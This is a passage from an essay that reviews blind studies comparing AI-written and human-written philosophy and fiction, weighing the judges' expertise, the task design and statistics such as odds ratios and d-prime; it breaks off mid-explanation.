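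Most of what can go wrong in philosophical writing also can't be seen in a single paragraph. In 100 words, an author can state a position and perhaps give a reason for it, but has no room to answer a serious objection or to develop a long argument that might contradict itself. The team did not aim to produce publishable papers and left longer texts to future research. They also assumed that Dennett experts would have reliably identified the model in a conversation that allowed follow-up questions.

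Using a single author let the team ask a question with a right answer, "Which of these did Dennett write?", and put it to specialists in his work, who are about the most demanding judges available. But Dennett may be easier or harder to imitate than other philosophers. The team doubted that his style was especially easy to imitate, which is plausible given his taste for jokes, but they didn't test any other philosopher this way.

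GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the 51% isn't an estimate of how experts would do now. They might do worse, because current models write far better, or they might do better, because a chatbot with strong habits of its own could be easier to spot than a cruder model that had absorbed Dennett's. DigiDan didn't persuade its makers that philosophers were replaceable. In July 2026 one of them, Eric Schwitzgebel, was arguing against AI-written philosophy papers, in a piece that readers debated under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026).

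### Professors against GPT over three years

Judges did assess quality in the three-year study Weinberg described, in which philosophers became stricter about what counts as philosophical thinking. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's numbers.

Every year from 2023 to 2025, the judges submitted questions they thought would best distinguish a human answer from a machine's. They reviewed one another's questions anonymously and wrote the scoring guide together. The questions included a request for a rigorous argument that we have free will and a comparison of Taoist non-action with the Stoic ideal of living in accordance with nature. Eleven professors with PhDs in philosophy answered one question each, while a GPT model answered all of them. The judges then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

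| Year | Model | Mean score, AI | Mean score, professors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on every dimension. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). It also led on accuracy (4.5 to 4.1), clarity (4.6 to 4.2), argumentative rigour (4.4 to 3.9) and philosophical depth (4.1 to 3.7). The overall score is a plain average of all six, so half of it depends on accuracy, clarity and coherence, at which chatbots excel. On rigour, depth and originality alone, the AI's average lead was 0.37 points.

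The design has two strengths. The judges could choose questions they expected the AI to answer badly, and they also scored human answers every year, so we can partly correct for changes in their standards. The same 11 professors scored 0.46 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. They may have improved, the later questions may have suited them better, or the judges may have become more generous. If greater generosity explains the whole rise, the AI's real gain was about one point rather than one and a half, which is still large.

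The study is a weak human baseline, though, partly because the judges were less qualified than the people they were judging. Of the 16 who started, only four had a PhD and three were undergraduates. An undergraduate can tell whether an answer is clear, but may not know the literature well enough to judge its originality. Meng and colleagues also report losing two judges in 2024 and two more in 2025, which leaves 12, although their table of participants seems to show 14 in the final year.

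The professors had little reason to do their best, since each participant received 40 RMB a year (less than six US dollars). Their questions were also assigned at random, although the group included logicians, metaphysicians and specialists in aesthetics. A logician who drew the question about Taoism and Stoicism would have answered as an educated amateur. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether GPT-4.5 has broader knowledge than a professor, which nobody doubts, but a poor test of whether it can match professors in their own specialties.

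Length alone could also explain some of the AI's lead. Meng and colleagues mention no word limit and don't report how long the answers were. A language model will readily produce several orderly paragraphs on John Rawls and algorithmic bias, while a busy professor might write one. Longer answers have more room for the nuance and counterarguments that earn points under the scoring guide.

The human sample is also small. Each professor contributed one answer, so the human average for each year rests on 11 texts, and a single answer that scored 2 instead of 4 would lower it by 0.18 points. Meng and colleagues don't report how widely the scores varied, so readers can't judge whether the AI's lead of 0.44 is large. If the professors' answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.47, which is more than the AI's lead. With a standard deviation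 of 0.5, the margin would be about 0.34, and the lead would probably be real. Meng and colleagues call the professors' lead in 2023 significant but give no test, and their methods section describes the data analysis as ongoing. They also include a chart of completion times for people, AI, and people working with AI, although the method mentions neither timing nor such collaboration.

I would keep the result because the change from −0.60 to +0.44 is large and in the direction that anyone who used the three models would expect.

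### Why the interviews and the ratings diverged

The judges' opinion of the AI as a philosopher did not improve as its scores rose. In the 2023 interviews, one professor recalled dismissing ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants treated AI as a useful assistant for tasks such as sorting definitions. In 2025 they denied, more firmly than before, that it could think philosophically. They said it lacked originality, though that same year they rated its answers more original than the professors'.

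Meng and colleagues suspect that the scoring guide failed to capture what the judges cared about most, such as the courage to commit to a value or the willingness to question one's own premises. If so, the AI had learned the form of profound writing without the perplexity that produces it. In a later version of the paper, which Weinberg quotes, the researchers call the divergence "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that participants kept their settled beliefs about AI even as its performance in the blind ratings improved. Weinberg suggests a more cynical explanation, defensive goalpost-moving, and suspects that both explanations may be partly right.

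Another possible explanation is that the interviews and the ratings were mostly about different things. A reader can find an encyclopaedia entry clear, accurate and rigorous without believing that the encyclopaedia understands anything. Several of the complaints in the interviews also concerned abilities that the ratings didn't test. For example, a judge who scores a finished answer can't see how a chatbot responds to objections. When one participant challenged a chatbot's argument for free will with a *reductio ad absurdum*, a demonstration that a claim leads to absurd consequences, the chatbot repeated its original points or brought in irrelevant theories.

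The two sets of opinions clearly conflict only on originality, the dimension with the smallest gap. The conflict amounts to 0.2 points in a comparison with 11 human answers. It may be real, but it is too little evidence to conclude that a dozen philosophers acted in bad faith.

A future study could separate these explanations with little extra work by asking the judges, after scoring each answer, to guess who wrote it. If they gave lower scores to answers they thought were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them, prejudice would be part of the explanation. If they recognised the AI's answers and still gave them high marks, their scepticism would have to be about something other than the quality of the text.

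### Moral advice and who judged it

Research on moral judgement has already found a prejudice of this kind. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by people or language models. The participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and they favoured the models' in particularly hard moral cases. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of its actual source.

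Participants seem to have relied partly on surface features. Length, typos, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit vocabulary such as "lives" and "save" influenced both their guesses about authorship and their agreement with the text. They tended to reject cost-benefit reasoning, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected it from an AI. If so, readers in such a test would mistake a human utilitarian's argument for a machine's and mark it down. Hiding authors' names doesn't remove this bias, because it depends on who judges suspect wrote the text.

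The abstract describes the judges only as "participants", so the results are best read as evidence about how people react to moral arguments. Agreeing with a justification is also different from thinking it is well argued. A philosopher may admire a paper but reject its conclusion, as examiners routinely do.

A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with published advice from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah's columns are finished work by a leading figure in the field, which neither the Dennett study nor the three-year study had. The judges were members of the American public, and they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher on qualities such as thoughtfulness and trustworthiness. Their ratings are a good measure of how the advice comes across to people who might take it. But other ethicists might not have agreed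 with them, since online participants in the Dennett study could barely tell the philosopher from GPT-3.

### Full-length essays

As of early December 2026, there is no known blind comparison of full-length philosophy papers by AI and by people. Interest in one is growing. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) mentions efforts to test and measure AI's capacity for philosophical research, and journals have already published AI-written articles.

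Takeshita and Matsuda (2026) describe in *AI哲学者* (Japanese for "AI philosopher") a system they built to write commentaries of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 words on philosophy papers. The system proposes five ideas, picks the best, plans the structure paragraph by paragraph, prepares an outline and writes the text, criticising and revising its work at each stage. Each commentary costs about a dollar. They tested the system on their own paper about Dennett's views on thought experiments, so they were well placed to judge the result. They found the summaries hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. The criticism was well organised and identified weaknesses in their argument, though it sometimes lacked depth.

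Their scores, however, came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which gave its own commentaries more than 85 points out of 100. To check for favouritism, the researchers had GPT-5 mark the commentaries as well, and it also ranked GPT-5.2's first. This gives some support to the ranking of the models but none to the 85 points, because no human-written commentary was marked in the same way. GPT-5.2's five commentaries all attacked the paper's reasoning and made similar points, so a referee might be impressed by one but tired of them by the fifth. Takeshita and Matsuda leave a test with hidden authorship, under conditions close to peer review, for future work.

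Human experts are now judging AI essays in the first AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell. The competition aims "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*) in a way that philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026, each with a report on how they produced it. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, though the rules allowed some human guidance. The announced judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and nine other philosophers, and the organisers expect to publish the results at the end of January 2027.

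These judges are much stronger than those in the Chinese study, and the essays are long enough to contain a real argument. But the announced format calls only for AI-generated essays, so it has no human baseline. The judges can rank the entries against one another and decide whether the winner deserves publication, which would be a valuable criterion-referenced verdict. They won't be able to compare it with what a philosopher would have written for the same competition. They will also know that they are reading AI. If they share the bias that Garcia and colleagues found, they may be harder on the essays than on a colleague's. The organisers could have solved both problems by mixing in a few unpublished essays by philosophers and telling the judges only that some entries were human.

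The choice of judges may also affect the result. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but notes that it leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. A winning essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief and evidence mathematically, would be weak evidence of how well AI writes about the meaning of life.

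It will also be hard to tell how far the competition has measured the AI's ability rather than the human entrant's. An entrant may have generated hundreds of essays and picked the best. At the other extreme, an AI agent calling itself Clips told Weinberg that it had written an essay with no human-supplied premises but couldn't enter it, because every entry needs a human "custodian" to provide a name and email address. Weinberg wondered whether the message was a joke. The reports on method should help readers distinguish the two kinds of entry, if the organisers publish them and the entrants are candid.

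A prize planned for 2027 comes closer to a blind comparison. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-off award in the philosophy of mind for essays that may have had help from AI, alongside its traditional prize. AI use is optional, and authors have to remove anything that reveals whether they used a model or which one. The judges could therefore read both human and AI-assisted essays without knowing which is which. Authors will decide whether to report a paper as human-only or AI-assisted. If the foundation published the judges' scores for each group, philosophers would have some blind evidence about full-length work. However, authors who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and people who write without it can enter the traditional prize instead.

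## Blind studies in creative writing

Blind studies provide better evidence about fiction than about philosophy, because researchers have persuaded trained writers both to write for a comparison and to judge it. In the most careful experiment so far, the winner depended on how the researchers prepared the model and who judged. The human participants were talented young writers imitating famous ones, so the experiment can't show how AI compares with the famous writers themselves.

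### Fifty authors and their imitators

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from American programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance.

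With the help of five doctoral students in English, the researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and one passage by each. For each author, three writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what happens in the chosen passage. They then wrote their own version of the passage in the author's voice, in at most 450 words. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary described a narrator who replays news footage of the 11 September attacks and watches a woman who resembles her missing friend leap from a tower. The writers had no deadline and earned $75 for each passage they wrote.

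The researchers tested the language models under two conditions. In the first, they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with exactly what the writers had received. For the second, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. They cut the books into passages, had a model summarise each passage, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the originals. The test used this same task, and each copy had been trained on most of its author's published work.

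Judges then saw a human and an AI version of the same scene, in random order and without names, and chose the better written one. In separate trials, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to its style. Three of the MFA writers and about 20 college-educated general readers, drawn from a pool of 516 recruited online, judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work.

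| Question | Model | MFA readers: odds ratio | MFA readers: share choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios are the published results, and they are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Here the researchers divided the odds that a reader chose the AI text by the odds that a reader chose the human text. But a reader who rejects one text has to choose the other, so if a share $p$ of readers choose the AI,

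$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The published figure is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. The shares the paper reports for the fine-tuned models fit this formula. Someone who read 0.13 as ordinary odds would conclude that MFA readers chose the prompted AI's text about 11% of the time, when the real share was about 27%. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the prompting result as a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing. In ordinary odds, the preference was between 2.5 and 2.8 to 1, which is still clear.

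### Two papers, one experiment

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. This is the same experiment as in the earlier paper, not a replication, so it should be counted only once as evidence. Both papers describe 28 writers, the same 50 authors, 150 pairs with prompted models and 90 with fine-tuned ones. They also give the same ethics approval number and the same figures for how often the expert judges agreed.

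One paper had 131 general readers and the other had 516, and the two count votes differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon count each pair as a win for the text most of its judges chose, which tends to enlarge a lead. If three judges each had a 73% chance of choosing the human text and voted independently, the majority would choose it about 82% of the time. The same votes can therefore produce both "73% of expert votes" and "82.7% of pairs".

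### What fine-tuning changed

Prompted models produce recognisable prose. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, MFA readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated more likely to be AI-written. This link was much weaker for general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link for MFA readers before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

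Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's results more than the overall averages suggest, because those averages compare three prompted models with one fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that expert judges preferred the prompted GPT-4o's writing in only 12% of its pairs. Fine-tuning raised that share about fivefold.

The fine-tuned model's lead with MFA readers is less certain on quality than on style. The 95% confidence interval for quality, converted to shares, runs from about 52% to 63%. That interval accounts for differences between readers, but the result also depends on just 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. The researchers report that the AI was ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count pools both groups of readers, and general readers cast seven-eighths of the votes.

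The fine-tuned models also had help. Before anyone judged the excerpts, GPT-4o corrected their grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, and the researchers generated a new excerpt if the first had copied the original or left out part of the summary. They withheld the test passage from training but not the rest of the book, so the model that rewrote Moshfegh's scene had already trained on the surrounding novel. The writers had the 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from earlier reading. Anyone who wanted the best possible imitation would prepare the model this way, and it cost a median of $81 per author. But the writers, as far as the papers describe, had no comparable preparation or editing.

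Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results don't support their suggestion that fine-tuning made AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". They didn't test whether readers could identify the AI text, and the MFA readers' judgements of quality became more consistent after fine-tuning. Agreement among these readers rose from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.67, any two readers would have picked the same text in about 84% of pairs, so they evidently saw large differences between the texts. They preferred the AI's text in some pairs and the human's in others, and favoured the AI's slightly overall.

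### What trained and untrained readers prefer

General readers slightly preferred the AI's writing, even when the model had only a prompt. The AI received 57% of the vote, and with 2,850 votes a preference that small is easy to detect. Readers' tastes were very mixed. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, which means that two readers would have picked the same text only about 55% of the time, hardly more than by chance.

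The judges also had to explain each choice. General readers often said that the winning text flowed well or was easier to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", though long sentences are typical of Wallace's style. Trained readers wrote longer explanations (an average of 126 words, compared with 79) and quoted lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether a showy style was justified. In one pair, a trained reader admired an excerpt's idiosyncratic voice, while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the plainer excerpt.

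The form may have helped the AI too. Judges had to choose the better-written text, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as "natural and smooth writing". Language models are very good at writing smoothly. The form didn't list originality, though a trained reader could still reward it.

The experts' detailed reasons and higher agreement are some evidence that they were right and the general readers were wrong. But people who have taken similar courses may agree because they learned the same taste. In interviews afterwards, one of the writers compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of American MFA programmes. Experts can also favour writing that is easy to read. Another writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something more unusual.

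As with the moral advice, general readers can tell whether people will enjoy AI fiction but are poor judges of its literary merit. MFA-trained readers are better judges of that, but those studied were all between 25 and 35. A panel that included older critics and editors would have a wider range of tastes.

### The famous authors did not compete

The researchers used original passages by Han Kang and the other authors only as a reference for style. They left these passages out of the contest because judges might have recognised them or found them online. Han Kang wrote nothing for the experiment, so it doesn't show that AI outwrote Nobel laureates, though reports of it easily give that impression.

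The writers who did compete were a strong group. Several have since signed with major publishers or won Stegner Fellowships, which are among the most competitive in American fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that MFA-trained writers can stand for expert writers in general, partly because most of the young novelists on The New Yorker's 2010 "20 under 40" list had the degree. But the list doesn't show that MFA-trained writers are typically experts, since most people with an MFA never become celebrated novelists.

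Imitation is also an odd way to measure a writer. As Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge, MFA-trained writers may not be especially good mimics, and some of the best novelists would probably imitate Hemingway badly. The summary already gave the characters and events, so neither side had to invent a story worth telling. Nor did either side have to create the voice it was copying, which is part of what readers admire in Atwood.

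The result for experts is roughly that MFA-trained readers preferred a fine-tuned GPT-4o's imitations of 30 living authors to those by MFA-trained writers 58% of the time on quality and 74% on style. The imitations were up to 450 words long, and the result doesn't show whether AI can match the best work of Han Kang or Atwood. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might please these judges with only a prompt.

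The design makes more sense for the researchers' own purpose. They wanted to know whether AI trained on an author's books could produce substitutes that compete in the market, which matters in American copyright law. A publisher that wanted something in the style of a famous author might well hire a young writer.

### Contests with established authors

Other studies did compare AI with established authors. The academic ones tested models that are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the studies differed in whose writing they used and who judged it.

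*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) used 12 stories by professional writers from The New Yorker. GPT-4 summarised the plots, and *CreativityPrism* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them, confirms this. One summary describes a new mother who leaves a maternity ward with a baby she realises isn't hers, and is inexplicably happy about it. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary, producing 36 AI stories to compare with the 12 human ones. The stories averaged about 1,400 words.

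Ten creative writing experts then judged the stories, three experts to each, using 14 yes-or-no tests that the researchers had drawn up with another group of experts. One test, for example, concerns the ending. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. Because the stories were judged against fixed criteria, the scores show that the AI stories were weak as well as worse than the human ones.

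The human stories had the advantages good fiction normally gets, since the writers chose their own subjects and The New Yorker, a highly selective magazine, picked the stories. That makes them suitable for testing a claim about elite fiction. But the models had to write up somebody else's plot, and *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is only part of what a writer does. A judge who reads The New Yorker might also have seen one of the stories before.

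Marco and colleagues wanted equal conditions, so they gave the prominent novelist Patricio Pron the same task as GPT-4 Turbo. Pron has won the Alfaguara Prize, one of the most prestigious in Spanish-language fiction, and in 2010 the magazine Granta named him among the 22 best young writers in Spanish. He and GPT-4 Turbo each invented 30 film titles, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one set of synopses in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 on qualities such as originality, attractiveness and the author's own voice.

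Pron outscored GPT-4 on every measure. His average for creativity was 1.94, about twice GPT-4's, and for originality of style he scored 1.70, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4 in Spanish and 0.63 in English. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity in 11 of about 360 assessments, but never from two judges for the same text.

GPT-4's scores for originality of style were 57% higher when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own. Pron did slightly better with GPT-4's titles, and explained that he disliked them so much that he "tried to take them in completely different directions". GPT-4's score therefore depended partly on who wrote the titles.

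The judges were not told who wrote each text, but they became better at spotting GPT-4's texts as they read more of them. This could have lowered its scores, since people enjoy creative writing less when they think AI helped to write it, as the University of Michigan reported in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Three of the judges had an additional clue because they read Pron in Spanish and GPT-4 in English, but on average they were no better at identifying the author. The researchers also chose not to refine their prompt because they considered careful prompting a form of collaboration. That is defensible if the question is what a machine does alone, but the MFA experiment shows how much preparation can help.

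Like the Dennett study in philosophy, this study tested one author. We can learn a good deal about Pron and GPT-4 Turbo from its sixty assignments, but much less about novelists in general.

#### Famous writers and untrained readers

Porter and Machery's poetry study, also from 2024, compared AI with the most distinguished human writers of any study here. ChatGPT-3.5 imitated poets including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 participants each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling the real poems from the imitations, and readers in a second experiment tended to like the AI's poems more. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) quotes Machery's conclusion that AI poems are now "more human than human".

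Those readers were not literary experts. A person who has never studied Chaucer may well prefer a poem that makes sense on first reading to a more difficult original. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) judges the imitations to be bad poetry. He is a computer scientist, not a critic, so his verdict is one reader's, but the two findings are compatible because most people can like a banal poem better than a great one.

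In March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz that asked readers to choose between five pairs of short passages. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred the AI's writing, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. The human passages came from writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their results, but the support is weak. The newspaper had asked the AI to choose a piece of strong writing and then produce its own version, so the AI selected the human passages it was compared against. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, complained that some of these passages weren't especially good and that one would be familiar to any reader of modern American poetry. The large number of readers doesn't make up for a poor selection of passages, because there were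 only five pairs.

FlowingData (2026) added that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and guessed that people would do better than AI on longer ones for now. Ben Mauk made a similar objection to both the quiz and the MFA experiment. He asked why attempts to prove AI can make literature keep relying on short excerpts and on models that imitate particular professionals.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence avoided excerpts by using flash fiction, complete stories a few hundred words long or less. He compared stories by award-winning authors with AI ones, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI's. Like Pron, these were established authors writing new work for the test. But being good at novels doesn't make someone good at flash fiction, and Thing of Things' *AIs can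 beat human fiction writers* found most of the human entries weak. The test also spoiled one of the better ones, Robin Hobb's, which builds up to the revelation that a girl has summoned a demon. Readers knew that the assigned subject was a demon and had just read seven other stories about one.

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and former Pulitzer finalist, reported in The New Yorker that even accomplished novelists had struggled to distinguish fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Her anecdote fits the MFA experiment, but we can't use an informal trial among a few readers to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

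### Why the results differ

| Study | Human authors | Judges | Length | Preparation of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Art or Artifice?* | Professionals, with stories from The New Yorker | 10 creative-writing experts | About 1,400 words | Prompt with a plot summary | Humans passed 84.7% of tests, AI 9% to 30% |
| Marco and colleagues | Patricio Pron | 6 critics and scholars | About 600 words | Prompt with a title | Pron ahead on every quality |
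| Porter and Machery | Famous poets | 1,634 people in the identification test, not literary experts | One poem | Prompt to imitate the poet | Identification slightly below chance, AI poems preferred |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted | MFA-trained writers imitating famous authors | 28 MFA-trained readers, 516 general readers | Up to 450 words | Prompt with 20 excerpts | AI chosen for quality by 27% of MFA readers and 57% of general readers |
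| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | The same writers, for 30 living authors | The same readers | Up to 450 words | Training on the author's complete works | AI chosen for quality by 58% of MFA readers and 70% of general readers |
| New York Times quiz | McCarthy, Le Guin and others, chosen by AI | More than 86,000 quiz-takers | Short passages | Prompt to write its own version | 54% preferred AI |

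Humans won when the judges had literary training and the model had only a prompt. The AI came out ahead in the other comparisons, sometimes only narrowly. The MFA experiment gives the best evidence that this pattern is not a coincidence, because it varied both the readers' training and whether the model was fine-tuned. For the same prompted excerpts, replacing MFA-trained readers with general readers raised the AI's share on quality from 27% to 57%. Keeping the MFA-trained readers but fine-tuning the model raised it to 58%. Making both changes raised it to 70%, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two groups of readers from 30 points to 12.

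The fame of the human authors seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Untrained readers preferred ChatGPT-3.5 to Shakespeare and Dickinson, while trained readers preferred MFA students to much better models than ChatGPT-3.5. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in genre, length and the questions readers were asked, and none of them varied only the human authors.

No study in the table had expert judges compare leading authors' own finished work with that of a current model prepared as thoroughly as Chakrabarty and colleagues prepared theirs. *Art or Artifice?* and the Pron contest used leading authors and expert judges but early models with simple prompts, and the fine-tuned models were compared only with MFA-trained imitators. The longest texts were short stories of about 1,400 words, so the table also contains no evidence about whether a model can sustain a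 plot or a character over a whole novel.

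## What to ask the judges

The judges in the blind studies answered four different kinds of question. The Dennett experts said which answer was his, and the MFA-trained readers said which excerpt was better. The philosophers in the three-year study scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and the experts who read stories from The New Yorker decided whether each one passed 14 tests. The four questions support different claims:

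| Question | What the answers measure | What they miss | A claim they can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one is human? | Whether judges can sort works by origin | Whether either work is any good | "These judges could not tell the model's essays from experts' essays" |
| Which one is better? | The order of two works | How far apart they are, and whether both are poor | "These judges preferred the model's essays to this group's" |
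| How good is it on each dimension? | The size of a difference and where it lies | Any quality that isn't on the list | "The model's essays are as rigorous as this group's, within a stated margin" |
| Does it meet this standard? | Whether a work passes a threshold | Differences among the works that pass | "The model's essays are good enough for this journal" |

### Spotted and preferred, or unnoticed and mediocre

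*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) put the first two questions to the same 286 American adults. They read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. A university student had written one explanation in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The judges first compared the explanations without knowing that a machine was involved, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to pick it out, which they did more often than chance.

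The researchers had predicted that the judges would fail at this second task. They suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4's explanations because they seemed better. If the team had run only an identification test, it would have recorded a defeat for the AI. (The human authors were undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, so the preference result comes from a modest baseline.)

Garcia and colleagues found something similar with two older models. Participants identified the source 64% of the time when the set included the weaker model's justifications and 71% of the time when it included the stronger model's. Yet the stronger model was the one whose answers they favoured over people's in the hardest dilemmas. Surface features such as length and typos affected whether participants agreed with a text only by changing their guesses about who wrote it. Much of what helps judges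 spot a machine may therefore not directly affect what they think of the argument.

The opposite also happens. When asked whether we have free will, Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has it, and joked that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost it. Eight of the 25 experts picked this answer as his. Eleven picked a machine answer that called the question "huge and complex", said there are different types of freedom, and gave one example, freedom from physical constraint. Any introductory textbook makes the same points. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that this is a standard talking point among philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will is compatible with determinism, which probably explains its appeal.

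Another machine answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts gave it 1.20 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, but the online participants, who rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher, gave it 3.59, above their average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers.

### Can identification stand in for quality?

Schwitzgebel and colleagues used an identification test because philosophical quality is hard to measure. Studies that ask for direct ratings of quality often have few judges, who disagree with each other and use inconsistent scales. An identification question has a right answer, so the judges don't have to agree on what good philosophy is. The researchers assumed that if specialists struggle to tell a machine's answers from those of one of the world's best-known philosophers, the machine's answers are probably good too.

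For this to work, the judges have to sort the texts by the features that make them good. Sometimes they seem to have done this. 72% of the experts found Dennett's answer on what a self is, and 64% found his answer on whether animals can suffer. Later conversations suggested that style and content had guided them. But the questions about Chalmers and Fodor contained the nicknames, and on free will and robots the experts were drawn to whatever sounded most like the Dennett they knew. So the score probably had little to do with which answer was better on at least four of the ten questions.

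A judge who notices that one essay is better still has to decide whether a human wrote it. Suppose 20 ethicists compare the model's essay with a philosopher's, and all 20 see that the model's is better. Ten of them expect machines to write badly, so they attribute the better essay to the philosopher. The other ten expect machines to write well, so they correctly attribute it to the model. The study would report 50% correct, the same as guessing, even though every judge saw which essay was better.

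Something like this seems to have happened with poetry. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that accuracy in Porter and Machery's study was 46.6%, and that readers rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. The 1,634 participants made more than 16,000 guesses, so a result that far below 50% is hard to explain by chance. The participants had apparently noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

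Whether judges can identify the machine's work is reasonable indirect evidence of its quality only when the human works are excellent, the judges know what makes them excellent, and clues to authorship unrelated to quality have been removed. If such judges still perform at chance over many works, a large gap in quality would be surprising. But if judges do identify the machine's work, we learn almost nothing about how good it is.

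### Comparing tests with different numbers of options

The Dennett experts' score of 51% sounds like a coin toss, but they were choosing among five answers. *D-prime*, written $d'$, measures how well judges tell two kinds of item apart, whatever the number of options. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence. Applied to the Dennett study, the standard model has three steps:

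1. Each answer gives the judge an impression of how much it sounds like Dennett, which we can treat as a number.
2. These impressions vary. Those from the machine's answers follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those from Dennett's answers follow the same curve moved up by $d'$.
3. The judge picks the answer with the highest number, and makes a mistake whenever a machine answer happens to come out above Dennett's.

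Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, used this model to calculate the probability $P$ of a correct choice among $M$ options:

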